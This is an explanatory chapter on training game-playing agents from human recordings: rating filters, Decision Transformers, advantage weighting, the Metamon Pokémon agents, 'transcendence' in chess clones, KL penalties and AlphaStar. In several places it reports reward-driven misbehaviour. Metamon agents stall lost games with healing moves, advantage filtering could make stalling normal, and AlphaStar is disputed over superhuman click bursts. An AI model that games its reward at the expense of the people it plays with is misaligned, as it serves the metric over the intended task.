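A player's long-term record is more informative than a single result. Suppose the developers of the strategy game keep only players who won at least 60 of their last 100 games. If the early attack were the only difference between players, about 1% of those with the habit would qualify, compared with nearly 10% of the rest. The share of players with the habit would fall to 14%, but the filter would discard more than 95% of all players. In a real game, this share would fall by less because many other skills affect a player's record.

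### AlphaStar's strong players

AlphaStar's developers filtered human games by both rating and result. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes how they first trained a separate network for each of the game's three races to imitate people. This training used 971,000 replays from players rated above 3500, the top 22%. They then fine-tuned the networks on 16,000 winning replays by players rated above 6200. When both sides played Protoss, one of the races, fine-tuning raised the win rate against the game's built-in "Elite" bot from 87% to 96%.

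The agents still played far worse than the people whose games they were fine-tuned on. On the public ladder, they reached an average rating of 3,699, above 84% of human players. That is about 200 points above the minimum for the first set of replays and 2,500 below the minimum for the second. By the game publisher's rating formula, a player rated 3,699 would beat one rated 6,200 less than once in 100,000 games. The agents' ratings are rough because each is based on 30 games, but no plausible error could explain a gap that large.

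Some of the weakness may have come from habits learned in the first stage, which 16,000 games were too few to replace. Much of it probably came from errors in copying the players, because players rated above 6200 don't make enough mistakes to explain it. Vinyals and colleagues report no ladder rating from before the fine-tuning, so it is unclear how much the stronger players' games improved results against people.

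The team wanted the imitation stage to produce a varied policy, because the later reward training would begin from it, so they did not use only the best games from the start. They also gave the network a summary of each recorded player's strategy, including the first 20 buildings and units the player made. The network could then learn many strategies without blending them, and the developers could ask for a particular one.

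### Asking for a better result

Labels can mark quality as well as strategy. Maia-2 takes the players' ratings as input, and CICERO's developers set its rating to the highest band during play. The Decision Transformer (2021) uses the score instead. At each step of a recorded game, the model receives the total reward the player went on to collect. When the model plays, its designers supply the total they want. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the recorded game to a sentence and the desired score to a prompt.

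If the label is simply a win or a loss, Bayes' rule gives the probabilities that the model should learn:

$$\pi(a \mid s, \text{win}) = \pi(a \mid s)\,\frac{P(\text{win} \mid s, a)}{P(\text{win} \mid s)}$$

Here $\pi(a \mid s)$ is how often players take action $a$ in situation $s$. The fraction is their chance of winning after that action divided by their overall chance of winning from that situation. The formula gives the same probabilities that a clone would learn from the winners' games alone. With enough data, a model asked for a win will therefore still attack too early 57.6% of the time in the strategy game and capture the pawn 32% of the time in the chess example.

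The practical difference is that a labelled model also trains on the losing games, which can teach it about situations that are rare in the winning ones. This benefit may not justify the extra complexity. *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Omori, Dong and Ross, 2025) compared the two approaches on robot-arm and walking tasks with rare rewards. Dropping the low-scoring attempts and cloning the rest worked at least as well as the Decision Transformer. The tasks weren't human gameplay, but the result is what we would expect from the formula.

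Someone also has to choose the score to ask for. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that this can take a lot of tuning if nobody knows what score is achievable. A high target can favour luck over skill. Suppose a card game offers a safe move worth 5 points and a gamble that scores 10 points one time in ten and otherwise nothing. The gamble is worth only 1 point on average, but a model asked for 10 points will always take it, because every player who scored 10 had gambled. Rating labels largely avoid this problem, since one lucky game hardly changes a player's rating.

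### Judging single actions

A player can lose a game after making forty good moves and one terrible one. Filtering games by result discards all forty-one moves. Offline reinforcement learning, which trains on a fixed set of recorded games and a reward without playing new games, can still learn from the forty good ones.

A common version trains two networks. One is the policy. The other, called the critic, estimates $Q(h, a)$, the total reward to expect after taking action $a$ when the game so far is $h$. The critic learns by comparing its estimate at one step with the reward that followed plus its own estimate at the next step. Subtracting the average over the actions that the policy might take gives the action's advantage:

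$$A(h, a) = Q(h, a) - \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi}\,[\,Q(h, a')\,]$$

The policy then trains with the loss used in behaviour cloning, except that each recorded action has a weight $w$:

$$L = -\sum_t w(h_t, a_t)\,\log \pi(a_t \mid h_t)$$

Setting every weight to 1 gives ordinary behaviour cloning. A binary filter sets the weight to 1 if the advantage $A$ is positive and to 0 otherwise. A softer version uses $\exp(\beta A)$, so better actions count for more but few are ignored entirely. $\beta$ controls how sharply the weights differ.

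In the chess example, the players win 22% of their games from this position on average. The capture's advantage is therefore −12 percentage points, and the safe move's is +28. A binary filter with accurate estimates removes all 70 captures, but it also removes the early attack, even though its advantage is only −2 points.

| Method | Pawn capture | Early attack |
|---|---|---|
| Copy every game | 70% | 60% |
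| Copy only the winners, or ask for a win | 32% | 57.6% |
| Copy only actions with a positive advantage | 0% | 0% |

The zeros depend on the critic being accurate, which is much harder for small flaws. Telling a 48% win rate from a 53% one with reasonable confidence takes about 1,700 records if the results are the only evidence. A real critic combines evidence from similar situations, which helps when they are in fact similar. It can also confuse the effect of a habit with the skill of the players who have it. If the players who attack early lose because they defend badly, the critic may underestimate the early attack.

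Offline reinforcement learning has produced much stronger StarCraft agents than early cloning did. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023) trained agents only on recorded human games and reached a 90% win rate against the earlier AlphaStar cloning agent. We can't tell from the win rate which of the human players' habits disappeared.

### Learning from Pokémon players

The most detailed comparison comes from Metamon, a project that trains agents on Pokémon battles between people. In these battles, each player brings a team of creatures and can't see all of the opponent's team. On each turn, both players secretly choose whether to use a move or switch creatures, and chance affects the result.

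*Human-Level Competitive Pokémon via Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning with Transformers* (Grigsby, Xie and colleagues, 2025) used more than 475,000 battles collected from Pokémon Showdown, a website with thousands of daily players. The battles covered the four oldest generations of the game and went back to 2014. People had saved them to study later, to share an amusing outcome or to record a tournament result, so they weren't a random sample. Each battle gave two training records, one from each player's side.

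The team trained networks with 15 million, 50 million and 200 million parameters, using plain cloning and several kinds of weighting. Most of the reward was for winning, with small amounts for things like dealing damage and recovering health. Offline reinforcement learning beat cloning at every size in games against a smaller cloned agent. The choice of weighting rule made little difference.

The largest of these offline agents then played people on the website. Depending on the generation, it had an estimated 41% to 58% chance of beating a randomly chosen opponent. It won 221 of 446 games (50%), while the smallest clone won 140 of 378 (37%). These records are a poor measure of the gap because the agents also differed in size and the website matches stronger players with stronger opponents.

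Some of the clones' disadvantage came from bad guesses about missing data rather than from human mistakes. The website's records show only what a spectator saw, so they omit the move a player chose when a sleeping or paralysed Pokémon failed to act. Grigsby and colleagues first filled these gaps with guesses from a small, early clone. When they switched to a more accurate one, the 15-million-parameter clone improved so much that it overtook the 200-million-parameter clone, which had learned from the old guesses. The offline agents didn't improve, apparently because they had already learned to avoid the bad guesses. So some of the errors that the weighting removed came from the guesses rather than the players.

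UT-Austin-RPL's *Metamon*, the University of Texas group's public guide to the project, gives scores from a later tournament among its agents. Averaged over four generations and two sets of teams, the small clone with the corrected guesses scored 34.5%, and the much larger offline agent scored 36.5%. Offline reinforcement learning still scored higher, but by far less than the original comparison suggested.

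The missing information can also make a good decision look like a mistake. The researchers had to guess any parts of a player's team that the battle never revealed. If they wrongly guessed that a Pokémon knew a powerful move, its player might appear to have overlooked a move that was never available.

### Later agents relied less on human games

Adding battles between agents helped far more than changing the weighting. The best agent in the 2025 study trained on about four million records of such battles and one million of human play. The team's agents trained this way had a 64% to 80% chance of beating a random human opponent, depending on the generation.

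The extra battles had to be varied. In one experiment, Grigsby and colleagues trained an agent further on two million records of games against itself, using realistic teams. The agent then beat its earlier version in 59% to 64% of games but didn't improve consistently against people. After watching its games, the researchers concluded that it was playing as if every opponent were its earlier version. They returned to deliberately unusual teams and a wider mix of opponents.

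Other developers also reduced the share of human play. *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 competition in which PA-Agent, which built on Metamon, won in first-generation Pokémon. Over six further rounds of training, its developers cut the human share of the data from 100% to 10% to avoid what they called "low-quality decision interference". Other things changed over those rounds, including the selection of teams, so the win doesn't show how much the cut contributed.

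Kakuna, a Metamon agent from December 2025, was also trained with less weight on human games and had an 82% chance of beating a random human opponent in the first generation. TaurosV0, from May 2026, reached 83%, and a related system called TaurosEnsemble has held first place on the human ladder. UT-Austin-RPL credits almost all of the project's improvement to large, varied collections of battles between agents.

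In some of those collections, the play was deliberately more random. For Kakuna, the team gathered seven million records at a higher sampling temperature, so the agents chose unlikely moves more often. This gave the critic more evidence of how badly weaker moves turn out. Keeping only the best games would have removed much of that evidence.

### What selection costs

Strict filters leave a clone with fewer examples of recovering from mistakes. Weighting should lose fewer of these examples because it can keep a losing player's good moves. Even so, Metamon's agents sometimes made nonsensical decisions in long battles, especially against rare teams or uncommon strategies. Grigsby and colleagues compare this to the way errors are expected to accumulate when a model acts in sequence.

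Filters also reduce the amount and variety of data. The team tried training a small clone only on the winners' decisions, which cut its data in half. A rating filter can remove whole styles of play if strong players don't use them.

Luck makes results a less reliable sign of skill. The best Pokémon players have only a 74% to 90% chance of beating a randomly chosen opponent. If they played such opponents, a filter that keeps only the winner's side would discard the better player's side in 10% to 26% of games and keep the weaker opponent's.

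All three methods need a measure of quality, and a flawed measure can create new faults. Metamon's agents tend to use healing moves to prolong games they have clearly lost, which Grigsby and colleagues attribute to the small reward for recovering health. The agents also never forfeit, because none of their nine possible actions allows it, and the team acknowledges that this can make them frustrating opponents. In a task such as building a Minecraft house, the game provides no result, so people have to judge the recordings or write a reward themselves.

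Choosing better games also can't restore information that the model never receives. Each Pokémon can use a move only a limited number of times, but the team left these counts out of the agents' input because the replays recorded them unreliably. The final agents' most noticeable flaw in the 2025 study was losing by running out of moves. They could in principle keep count from memory, but did so only to a limited extent.

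Filtering by rating doesn't reduce conduct that ratings don't penalise. If players who insult their opponents win as often as everyone else, they will be just as common among the winners. If bad conduct helps players win, filtering makes it more common, as with the shortcut through the fence in the racing game. Suppose 20% of players stall until bored opponents quit. If they win 60% of their games and the rest win 47.5%, stallers will make up 24% of the winners.

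Weighting by advantage could make this much worse. Stalling has a positive advantage here and playing on a negative one, so an accurate binary filter would keep only the stalling. The method that best removes an early attack would make a minority's bad behaviour the agent's normal way of playing. The developers could subtract points for stalling, but they would first have to distinguish it from slow, careful thinking in hundreds of thousands of recorded games.

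## How can a copy play better than the people it copied?

Filters, labels and weights all need some measure of good play, such as a player's rating or the result of a game, but a cloned model can sometimes outplay its demonstrators without one. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained three chess models on games by players below a chosen rating, and two of them played better than anyone in their training data. The models learned by ordinary imitation, and the improvement came from making them stick more closely to their most probable moves after training.

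### Why an exact copy can't beat the best player

Zhang and colleagues call it transcendence when a model earns a higher average reward than any single demonstrator it learned from. The reward is whatever score measures good play, such as the chance of winning after each move. The model is not given this score during training.

Suppose three players face the same positions equally often and find a good move 50%, 60% and 70% of the time. A model that reproduces their combined move frequencies exactly is like someone who picks one of the three at random before every move and copies that person. It will find a good move 60% of the time, the average of the three. An average can't be higher than the largest number in it, so the model can't find good moves more often than the best player.

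More games or a bigger network won't help, because the proof already assumes unlimited data and a network that can represent any policy. It also assumes that each player supplies an equal share of the examples in every kind of position, which is often untrue of real records.

### Lowering the temperature

The sampling temperature changes how a trained model picks its moves. If the model gives move $i$ the probability $p_i$, then at temperature $\tau$ it plays that move with probability

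$$q_i = \frac{p_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}}$$

At a temperature of 1, nothing changes. Lower temperatures raise each probability to a higher power, which shrinks small probabilities much more than large ones. Dividing by the sum makes them add up to 1 again. As the temperature approaches 0, the most probable move takes all the probability. (The formula printed in *Transcendence* differs slightly but has the same limit.)

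Suppose 60% of players find the good move in a position, and the rest split between four bad moves, at 10% each. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability, which gives 0.6² = 0.36 for the good move and 0.1² = 0.01 for each bad move. The total is 0.40, so the model plays the good move 0.36 / 0.40 = 90% of the time.

In another position, 70% of players make the same tempting mistake and 30% find the good move, as with the pawn capture in the chess example. At the same temperature, the good move's share falls to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.49), or 15.5%.

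| Temperature | Good move when mistakes are scattered | Good move when most players share a mistake | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 30% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 15.5% | 52.8% |
| 0.25 | 99.7% | 3.3% | 51.5% |
| Always the top move | 100% | 0% | 50% |

If every player chose moves at these rates, a model that always took the top move would be right more often than any of them, but it would also make the shared mistake every time. The best temperature in this example is about 0.4, because lowering it further barely improves play in the first position and keeps making play in the second worse.

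A model can be right more often and still play worse. Suppose each scattered mistake lowers the chance of winning by 5 percentage points, while the shared mistake lowers it by 30. Over the two positions, an exact copy loses 0.4 × 5 + 0.7 × 30 = 23 points on average, while the model that always takes the top move loses 30.

Low temperatures can also remove actions that a player needs but rarely takes. If a shooter clone gives firing a probability of 20% in each frame, it will fire in about 6% of frames at a temperature of 0.5, and never if it always takes the most likely action. Pearce and Zhu's Counter-Strike agent had this problem, so they sampled its shots at random.

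### A vote among the players

Always choosing the model's top move amounts to taking a vote among the players it copied. Anderson and colleagues similarly compared Maia to a committee of weak players. In a blog post about the study, also titled *Transcendence*, Zhang and Malach (2024) imagine a beginner who always plays the loudest suggestion from an auditorium of players rated 1000. The beginner avoids any blunder that most of the audience notices, so he or she can play better than anyone in the room.

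The good move only has to get more votes than any other single move, so 30% is enough if the other 70% is spread over many mistakes. Zhang and colleagues prove that a model sampled at a sufficiently low temperature beats the best player exactly when always playing the move with the most votes would.

The vote can even work with a single demonstrator. If someone usually finds the best move but sometimes plays at random, a copy that always plays the person's most common move will leave out the random ones. It will not correct a mistake the person makes most of the time.

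### Chess models trained on weak players

To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues started from about a billion games played on Lichess between January and October 2023. They trained three ChessFormer models, each on games by players rated no higher than a set limit: 1000, 1300 or 1500. Each model had 50 million parameters and learned to predict the next character in the written record of a game. The models never received the rules or a picture of the board. In tests, a model lost if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

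The team tried temperatures from 0.001 to 1.5. Each rating came from 300 games, 100 against each of three levels of Stockfish. The team had rated these levels at about 1550, 1840 and 2140 by having them play the Maia bots on Lichess.

At a temperature of 0.001, the models limited to 1000 and 1300 both reached about 1500, although a later passage puts the 1000 model closer to 1450. They surpassed their players only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. The model limited to 1500 only roughly matched the strongest players in its data. Zhang and Malach say they got the idea for the study from the Maia bot trained on players rated 1100–1200, which also plays at about 1500.

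The team then studied 100 games in which the model limited to 1000 played the weakest Stockfish level. For each position where the model had to move, they sampled 100 moves from it at a temperature of 1 and used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each.

| Temperature | Average chance of winning | Played Stockfish's first choice | Played one of its top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8% | 22.6% | 56.3% |
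| 0.75 | 38.8% | 25.1% | 60.4% |
| 0.001 | 40.0% | 29.6% | 66.9% |

Lowering the temperature to 0.001 raised the chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points. Most of this came from large gains in a small number of positions, some over 5 points. In one position, Black's rook is pinned to the queen, and every move but one loses a lot of material. As the temperature falls, the model settles on the move that avoids this. Avoiding a few such losses in each game could explain much of the rise in rating, since a single blunder often decides a game between weak players.

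### Why did the third model fail?

Zhang and colleagues suspected that stronger players make less varied moves, so a vote has less to correct. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes extra random errors, but that the same relationship doesn't hold between 1500-rated and 2000-rated players.

To check this, the researchers took a million games from each dataset and found the positions that occurred more than 100 times, about 3,000 in each. They measured how evenly the players' choices were spread over the legal moves, on a scale from 0, where everyone plays the same move, to 1, where every legal move is equally common. Choices were spread most evenly in the dataset limited to ratings up to 1000 and least evenly in the one limited to ratings up to 1500.

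This fits their explanation but doesn't establish it. The comparison has only three datasets, and almost all the positions come from openings and endgames. The measure also doesn't separate good moves from bad ones. Agreement on a blunder lowers the spread just as agreement on the best move does, but voting then keeps the blunder.

The models may instead have reached a limit of their own. All three finished near 1500, which may be about as well as a small network can play without seeing the board or calculating ahead. A more recent model gives some support for this. *CHSM8* (Badanin, 2026) trained a 210-million-parameter network on more than a billion games between players rated at least 1800. The network always played its most probable legal move and reached 1837 on Stockfish's rating scale. Further training on games by players rated at least 2200, a minimum 400 points higher, brought the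 best resulting model only to 1890.

Stockfish's scale differs from Lichess's, so we can't tell from these figures whether either version surpassed its players. They do suggest that training on stronger players helps little once a network's own limits cause most of its mistakes. Training a larger ChessFormer on the same games could help show what held the smaller one back. If the larger one rose well above 1500, the cause would not have been a lack of variety in the data.

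Zhang and colleagues write that their result shows the removal of errors, and is not evidence that a model can reason in new ways or find solutions that a human expert could not. Any move that wins the vote is one the model learned to predict from its players. A whole game of such moves can still be better than any of those players would manage.

### Individual and shared mistakes

Voting removes mistakes that differ from player to player, but it reinforces the ones they share. *Odds Law* (2026), a theoretical paper on how groups solve problems, gives the exact limit for a choice between two answers. As the number of voters grows, the chance that the majority is wrong approaches the share of situations in which each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. If half of all positions are like the one with the tempting mistake, even a billion players will vote for the wrong move half the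 time.

*Odds Law* also shows how much agreement between voters reduces the value of adding more of them. In terms of how much the result varies by chance, $n$ voters are worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\gamma}$$

independent ones, where $\gamma$ measures how strongly their votes are correlated. If $\gamma$ is 0.05, 100 players are worth about 17 independent voters, and no number of players is worth more than 20.

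Similarly, according to *Residual-as-Teacher* (2026), a student model trained on a teacher model's outputs can outperform one trained on the original data, because the teacher removes random noise from that data. But if the teacher makes systematic errors, the student can inherit them even with abundant data.

Zhang and colleagues don't divide ChessFormer's mistakes into shared and individual ones. The closest measurements come from language models answering multiple-choice questions. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) asked two small models 198 graduate-level science questions, at least 64 times each, and compared single answers with a majority vote of 64 answers. Majority voting resembles lowering the temperature because both favour the answer the model gives most often.

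| Model | Single answer correct | Majority vote correct | Questions on which voting did worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.2% | 36.9% | 56.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 27.3% | 31.3% | 65.7% |

Voting raised the overall scores of both Qwen and Llama, even though it lowered the chance of a correct answer on most questions. On the worst question, that chance fell by 47 points for Qwen and 46 for Llama. The overall scores rose because the chance increased by as much as 66 or 70 points on a few other questions.

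Asking different models doesn't necessarily help either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) had 15 models vote on legal questions. The majority was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but when models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

These figures don't measure how often chess players share their mistakes, since language models may agree for other reasons, such as similar training data. But Maia could often predict the exact wrong move a weak player would make, so many human mistakes must be shared. Developers could look for shared mistakes by running a clone at several temperatures. As the temperature falls, a mistake that few players make should become rarer, while one that most players make should become more common. This wouldn't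 show whether a mistake came from the players or from the copying, because a copying error can also be the model's most probable action.

### When players know different things

A group can do better than its best member if its members are good at different things. Zhang and colleagues prove this for players who each choose well in one kind of position and at random elsewhere. If the players vote on a move, the random choices spread over all the available moves, so the specialist's choice gets the most votes.

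In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), Abreu, Zhang and colleagues tested this and two other ways a model can surpass its demonstrators. They invented a world of fictional people and places, gave simulated experts some true and some false beliefs about it, and trained language models on what the experts wrote. In one test, 100 experts were each right about only 20% of the facts and made their errors independently. A model trained on their writing answered more than 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of 0. At a temperature of 1, it was only about as accurate as a single expert.

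This method fails when most people share a misconception, but a copy can still do well if the people who know better supply most of the relevant examples. Suppose one chess player finds a good move in 90% of openings and 50% of endgames, while another does the reverse. Each is right 70% of the time overall. If they supply equal numbers of opening examples and equal numbers of endgame examples, an exact copy is also right 70% of the time. If each supplies 80% of the examples in their own speciality, the copy is right 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82% of the time, so it beats both players without any change in temperature.

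When Abreu and colleagues tested this, each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. The model became almost perfectly accurate when there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about what they knew. It was less accurate when they wrote more often about things they didn't know.

Game records could make the copy play better or worse. Players tend to pick weapons, characters and openings they know well, which should help the copy. But weak players probably reach losing positions more often than strong ones do. If weak players who defend well 40% of the time supply 80% of those positions, and strong players who defend well 70% of the time supply the rest, the copy will defend well only 46% of the time. Dropping the weak players would help here, but it would also remove many examples of difficult positions.

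In the hardest test, the model had to combine facts when no single expert knew all of them. For example, one expert might know which town a person came from, while another knew who founded the town. A one-billion-parameter model named the founder of the person's home town in 34% of such cases, compared with 20% for a simple guessing rule. Its accuracy rose above 60% when it wrote out the name of the town first.

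A game-playing clone might similarly learn from one player where to find a key and from another which door it opens. The experiment shows that imitation can sometimes combine knowledge this way, but its experts were simulated, and the model first had to see many worked examples of combined facts.

### Working out who is good at what

Instead of relying on players to supply more examples of what they do well, a method can estimate their skills from the recordings. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, proposed an early version called ILEED. It doesn't need ratings or results, but it has to know who played which game. It assumes that demonstrator $i$ chooses action $a$ in situation $s$ with probability

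$$\pi_i(a \mid s) = \rho_i(s)\,\pi^*(a \mid s) + \frac{1-\rho_i(s)}{|A|}$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the best policy, $|A|$ is the number of possible actions, and $\rho_i(s)$ is the demonstrator's skill in that situation, from 0 (acting at random) to 1 (following the best policy). Training estimates the best policy and the demonstrators' skills together.

In one experiment, three simulated demonstrators each excelled at a different task in a simple grid world and acted almost at random in the other two. The best demonstrator scored 0.44 on average, while the policy learned from them scored 0.70. When all three demonstrators were good at every task, the advantage disappeared, with the policy scoring 0.89 and the best demonstrator 0.94.

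Beliaev and colleagues also divided Lichess players into five groups by rating. Without access to the ratings, ILEED ranked the groups in the right order from their king-and-pawn endgames, with estimated skills from 0.921 to 0.933.

ILEED's formula can't account for a mistake that most players share. Mixing a policy with random play makes the actions' probabilities more equal, but it never changes which action is most likely. If capturing a pawn is a mistake but 70% of players do it, ILEED will tend to treat the capture as the best move and may rate the players who avoid it as less skilled.

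*Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that allows for non-random mistakes. It assumes that every demonstrator mixes the same good policy with the same bad one, in different proportions, and trains a network to predict which demonstrator took each recorded action. If one person plays well 90% of the time and another only 10%, an action that nearly always comes from the first person is probably a good one.

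Using only the recordings, the method can separate the two kinds of action but can't identify which kind is good, so it sometimes gets them backwards. An expert still has to judge which way of playing is better, but only needs to check five examples. If most of those labels are wrong, the researchers reverse all the labels. Checking one example worked about as well.

After sorting the actions, the method trains an agent in a simulator, rewarding it for actions that look like the good ones. Pan and colleagues tried this on four simulated robots, using recordings from six simulated demonstrators whose actions were good between 10% and 90% of the time. The agents scored 94% to 107% as high as agents trained by another method on the good actions alone. When only 5% to 15% of each demonstrator's actions were good, the range was 80% to 107%.

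The method depends on differences between the recorded players. If strong players capture the pawn 20% of the time and weak players 80%, comparing them can show that the capture is associated with weaker play. If everyone captures it 70% of the time, there is no difference for the method to use.

### Joining parts of different games

One player may open a game well and then lose, while another recovers from a bad opening and wins. Combining the good parts of different recordings is known as trajectory stitching. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, methods that estimate the value of each situation can sometimes do this, because they can credit a good move in a lost game. A Decision Transformer is less reliable at it, because it learns to imitate complete recorded sequences. (Another approach, which the survey *Learning from Observation* (2025) describes, is to learn a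 reward from demonstrations ranked by quality.)

Ren, Hou and Song (2026), in *NEEDLEWORK*, developed a way to stitch recordings of people demonstrating tasks for a robot. Their program, NEEDLE, works as follows:

1. It looks for a moment in one recording from which it might be quicker to switch to a later part of another.
2. A network proposes a short series of actions, called a bridge, to get from the first moment to the second.
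3. A separate network predicts whether those actions would work and how many steps they would take.
4. If the bridge would save time, the program adds it to the training data.

Suppose a person folding a sweater has 200 steps left in one recording, while a similar moment in another recording is 90 steps from the end. If a 15-step bridge can connect them, the new route takes 105 steps instead of 200. NEEDLE can also connect a failed attempt to a successful one, which gives the robot examples of how to recover.

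Ren and colleagues tested each policy 50 times on each of two real tasks. NEEDLE's success rate was higher than the strongest competing method's by 24 percentage points at folding sweaters and 18 points at putting dishes in a rack. The competing policies they examined failed mainly by repeating an inefficient movement from the human demonstrations over and over. They inherited the movement from people, but the repetition was a copying error, since the people had eventually moved on.

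## Does training for victory remove inherited habits?

Lowering the sampling temperature makes an agent more likely to repeat mistakes that most players share. Reinforcement learning can remove these mistakes because it adjusts the policy based on game results rather than on how many players chose each action. But designers often start this training from a policy that imitates human play and penalise the agent for moving away from it, so some human habits can survive.

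### How a penalty preserves human play

The usual way to keep an agent close to human play is a KL penalty. For a single decision, the training looks for the probabilities $\pi(a)$ that maximise

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,v(a) \;-\; \lambda \sum_a \pi(a)\,\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_h(a)}$$

Here $v(a)$ is the value of action $a$, the reward the agent can expect after taking it, and $\pi_h(a)$ is the probability that the human copy chooses it. The first sum is the average reward. The second is the KL divergence, which measures how far the agent has moved from the copy. The penalty weight $\lambda$ sets how much reward the agent must gain to justify a given departure from human play.

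Setting the derivative to zero, while keeping the total probability at 1, gives the solution:

$$\pi(a) = \frac{\pi_h(a)\,e^{v(a)/\lambda}}{\sum_b \pi_h(b)\,e^{v(b)/\lambda}}$$

The agent multiplies the human probability of each action by a factor that grows with the action's value. Suppose players follow a habit 90% of the time and take a better action 10% of the time. The habit has a value of 0.4 and the better action 0.6. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the agent multiplies the odds of the better action over the habit by $e^{2}$, or about 7.4. Those odds rise from 1:9 to about 7.4:9, so the agent takes the better action about 45% of the time.

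| Penalty weight | Share of the better action | Share if the KL divergence is reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 12% |
| 0.1 | 45% | 59% |
| 0.05 | 86% | 78% |

The agent chooses the better action more often than the habitual one only when the penalty weight is below about 0.09. Above that, it usually follows the habit even if it correctly ranks the two actions.

An action that no player took has a human probability of zero, and no multiplier can raise it. Networks rarely give an action a probability of exactly zero, but a very small probability has nearly the same effect. At a weight of 0.05, an action with a human probability of one in a million would have to be worth 0.69 more than a near-certain habit to become equally common. If the values are chances of winning, that is an advantage of 69 percentage points, which few actions have.

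The last column of the table shows what happens if the two policies swap places in the KL divergence, as they do in the penalty that Baker and colleagues used for their Minecraft agent. The reversed penalty heavily penalizes the agent for abandoning anything people do, but it allows actions that people never take. If a third action in the example were worth 0.8 and no player had ever taken it, the best policy at a weight of 0.1 would take it 72.5% of the time. The agent would still have to try that action by chance during training to learn its value.

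### What reward training added to AlphaStar

AlphaStar (2019) began as a set of agents trained to imitate human players, one for each race in StarCraft II. Agents then played each other, receiving a reward of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training also applied a KL penalty throughout this stage for diverging from the original imitation agent. Some games added small rewards for following a build order or mix of units from a randomly chosen human game.

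An agent that trains only against its latest self can cycle through strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors, learning to beat its current strategy while forgetting how to beat an older one. Vinyals and colleagues therefore trained a league of agents. The main agents played against themselves and against saved versions of other agents, while agents called exploiters looked for weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole. The training ran for 44 days and produced almost 900 saved players.

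| Race | Rating of the human copy | Rating after reward training |
|---|---|---|
| Terran | 3,947 | 6,048 |
| Protoss | 3,607 | 6,275 |
| Zerg | 3,544 | 5,835 |

The finished agents ranked above 99.8% of active human players. Reward training removed or made up for most of whatever bad habits and copying errors had held back the agents that only imitated humans.

To find out how much the human data contributed to this, Vinyals and colleagues trained several versions in a simplified setting with one map, only Protoss-against-Protoss games, no exploiters and 10 billion training steps. They rated each version from 11,000 games, on a scale where a bot that never acts scores 0 and the game's built-in "Elite" bot scores 603.

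| Version | Test rating | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Reward training without human data | 149 | – |
| Human copy without reward training | 936 | 787 |
| Reward training that starts from the human copy | 1,020 | 84 |
| The same, with a KL penalty | 1,400 | 380 |
| The same, also guided by strategies from human games | 1,540 | 140 |

The version without human data was weaker than the game's "Very Easy" bot, which scored 418. Training the human copy for victory raised its rating by only 84 points, enough to win about 58% of games against the original copy. Adding the KL penalty raised the rating by another 380 points, which corresponds to winning about 83% of games against the version without the penalty.

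Penalizing an agent for departing from human play can help it win because the penalty keeps it trying strategies that people know to be worthwhile. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of an agent that has learned to fight with ground units. If it builds aircraft and handles them badly, it will lose more often, so the reward discourages aircraft before the agent has learned to use them. Using aircraft well takes thousands of correct actions in a row, which an agent is very unlikely to find by chance.

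The ratings show that human habits were useful on the whole, at least within 10 billion steps, but they don't show which bad habits disappeared. The other evidence is mostly anecdotal. AlphaStar's interface let it select units anywhere on the map and aim at off-screen locations more accurately than people can. It didn't seem to exploit these abilities, which Vinyals and colleagues attribute to its human starting point. But DeepMind's October 2019 blog post, *AlphaStar*, quotes the professional player Diego Schwimer as saying that its strategies and style were "entirely its own".

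### The dispute over useless clicks

One possible inherited habit, which StarCraft players call spam clicking, caused a public argument. Players click far more often than they need to, for example by sending a unit to the same place several times or switching back and forth between groups of units.

In December 2018, an earlier version of AlphaStar beat two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, 5–0 each. DeepMind's post *AlphaStar* (January 2019) reported that the agent averaged about 280 actions a minute, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO. It attributed the agent's low rate partly to learning from human replays. Five days later, DeepMind added that rapid-fire keys had inflated TLO's figure, and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

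Aleksi Pietikäinen, a critic of the matches, argued that human data was the cause of the bursts. According to Boing Boing's summary, the argument ran as follows:

1. The human replays were full of spam clicks, so the agent learned to spam click.
2. Training for victory failed to remove the habit.
3. Under a strict limit on actions, the useless clicks would have left too few for playing well, so DeepMind had to allow more.
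4. The agent then used the extra actions to control its units in battle at superhuman speed.

Others replied that spam clicks are easy to remove. A program could delete the replay clicks that changed nothing, or the designers could subtract a tiny amount of reward for each click. If spam clicking had been the only obstacle to a strict limit, DeepMind would have had an easy way around it. This makes the theory less likely, but it doesn't show that DeepMind used either remedy. A commenter in *Looks like the Deepmind Starcraft AI relied on superhuman speed after all*, a discussion on Boing Boing's forum, complained that Pietikäinen had called the idea "pure speculation" and had not tested it on the published replays.

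The first step of the argument has some support. Oriol Vinyals, who led the project, said after the matches that the agents often repeated move commands, which he attributed to imitation learning.

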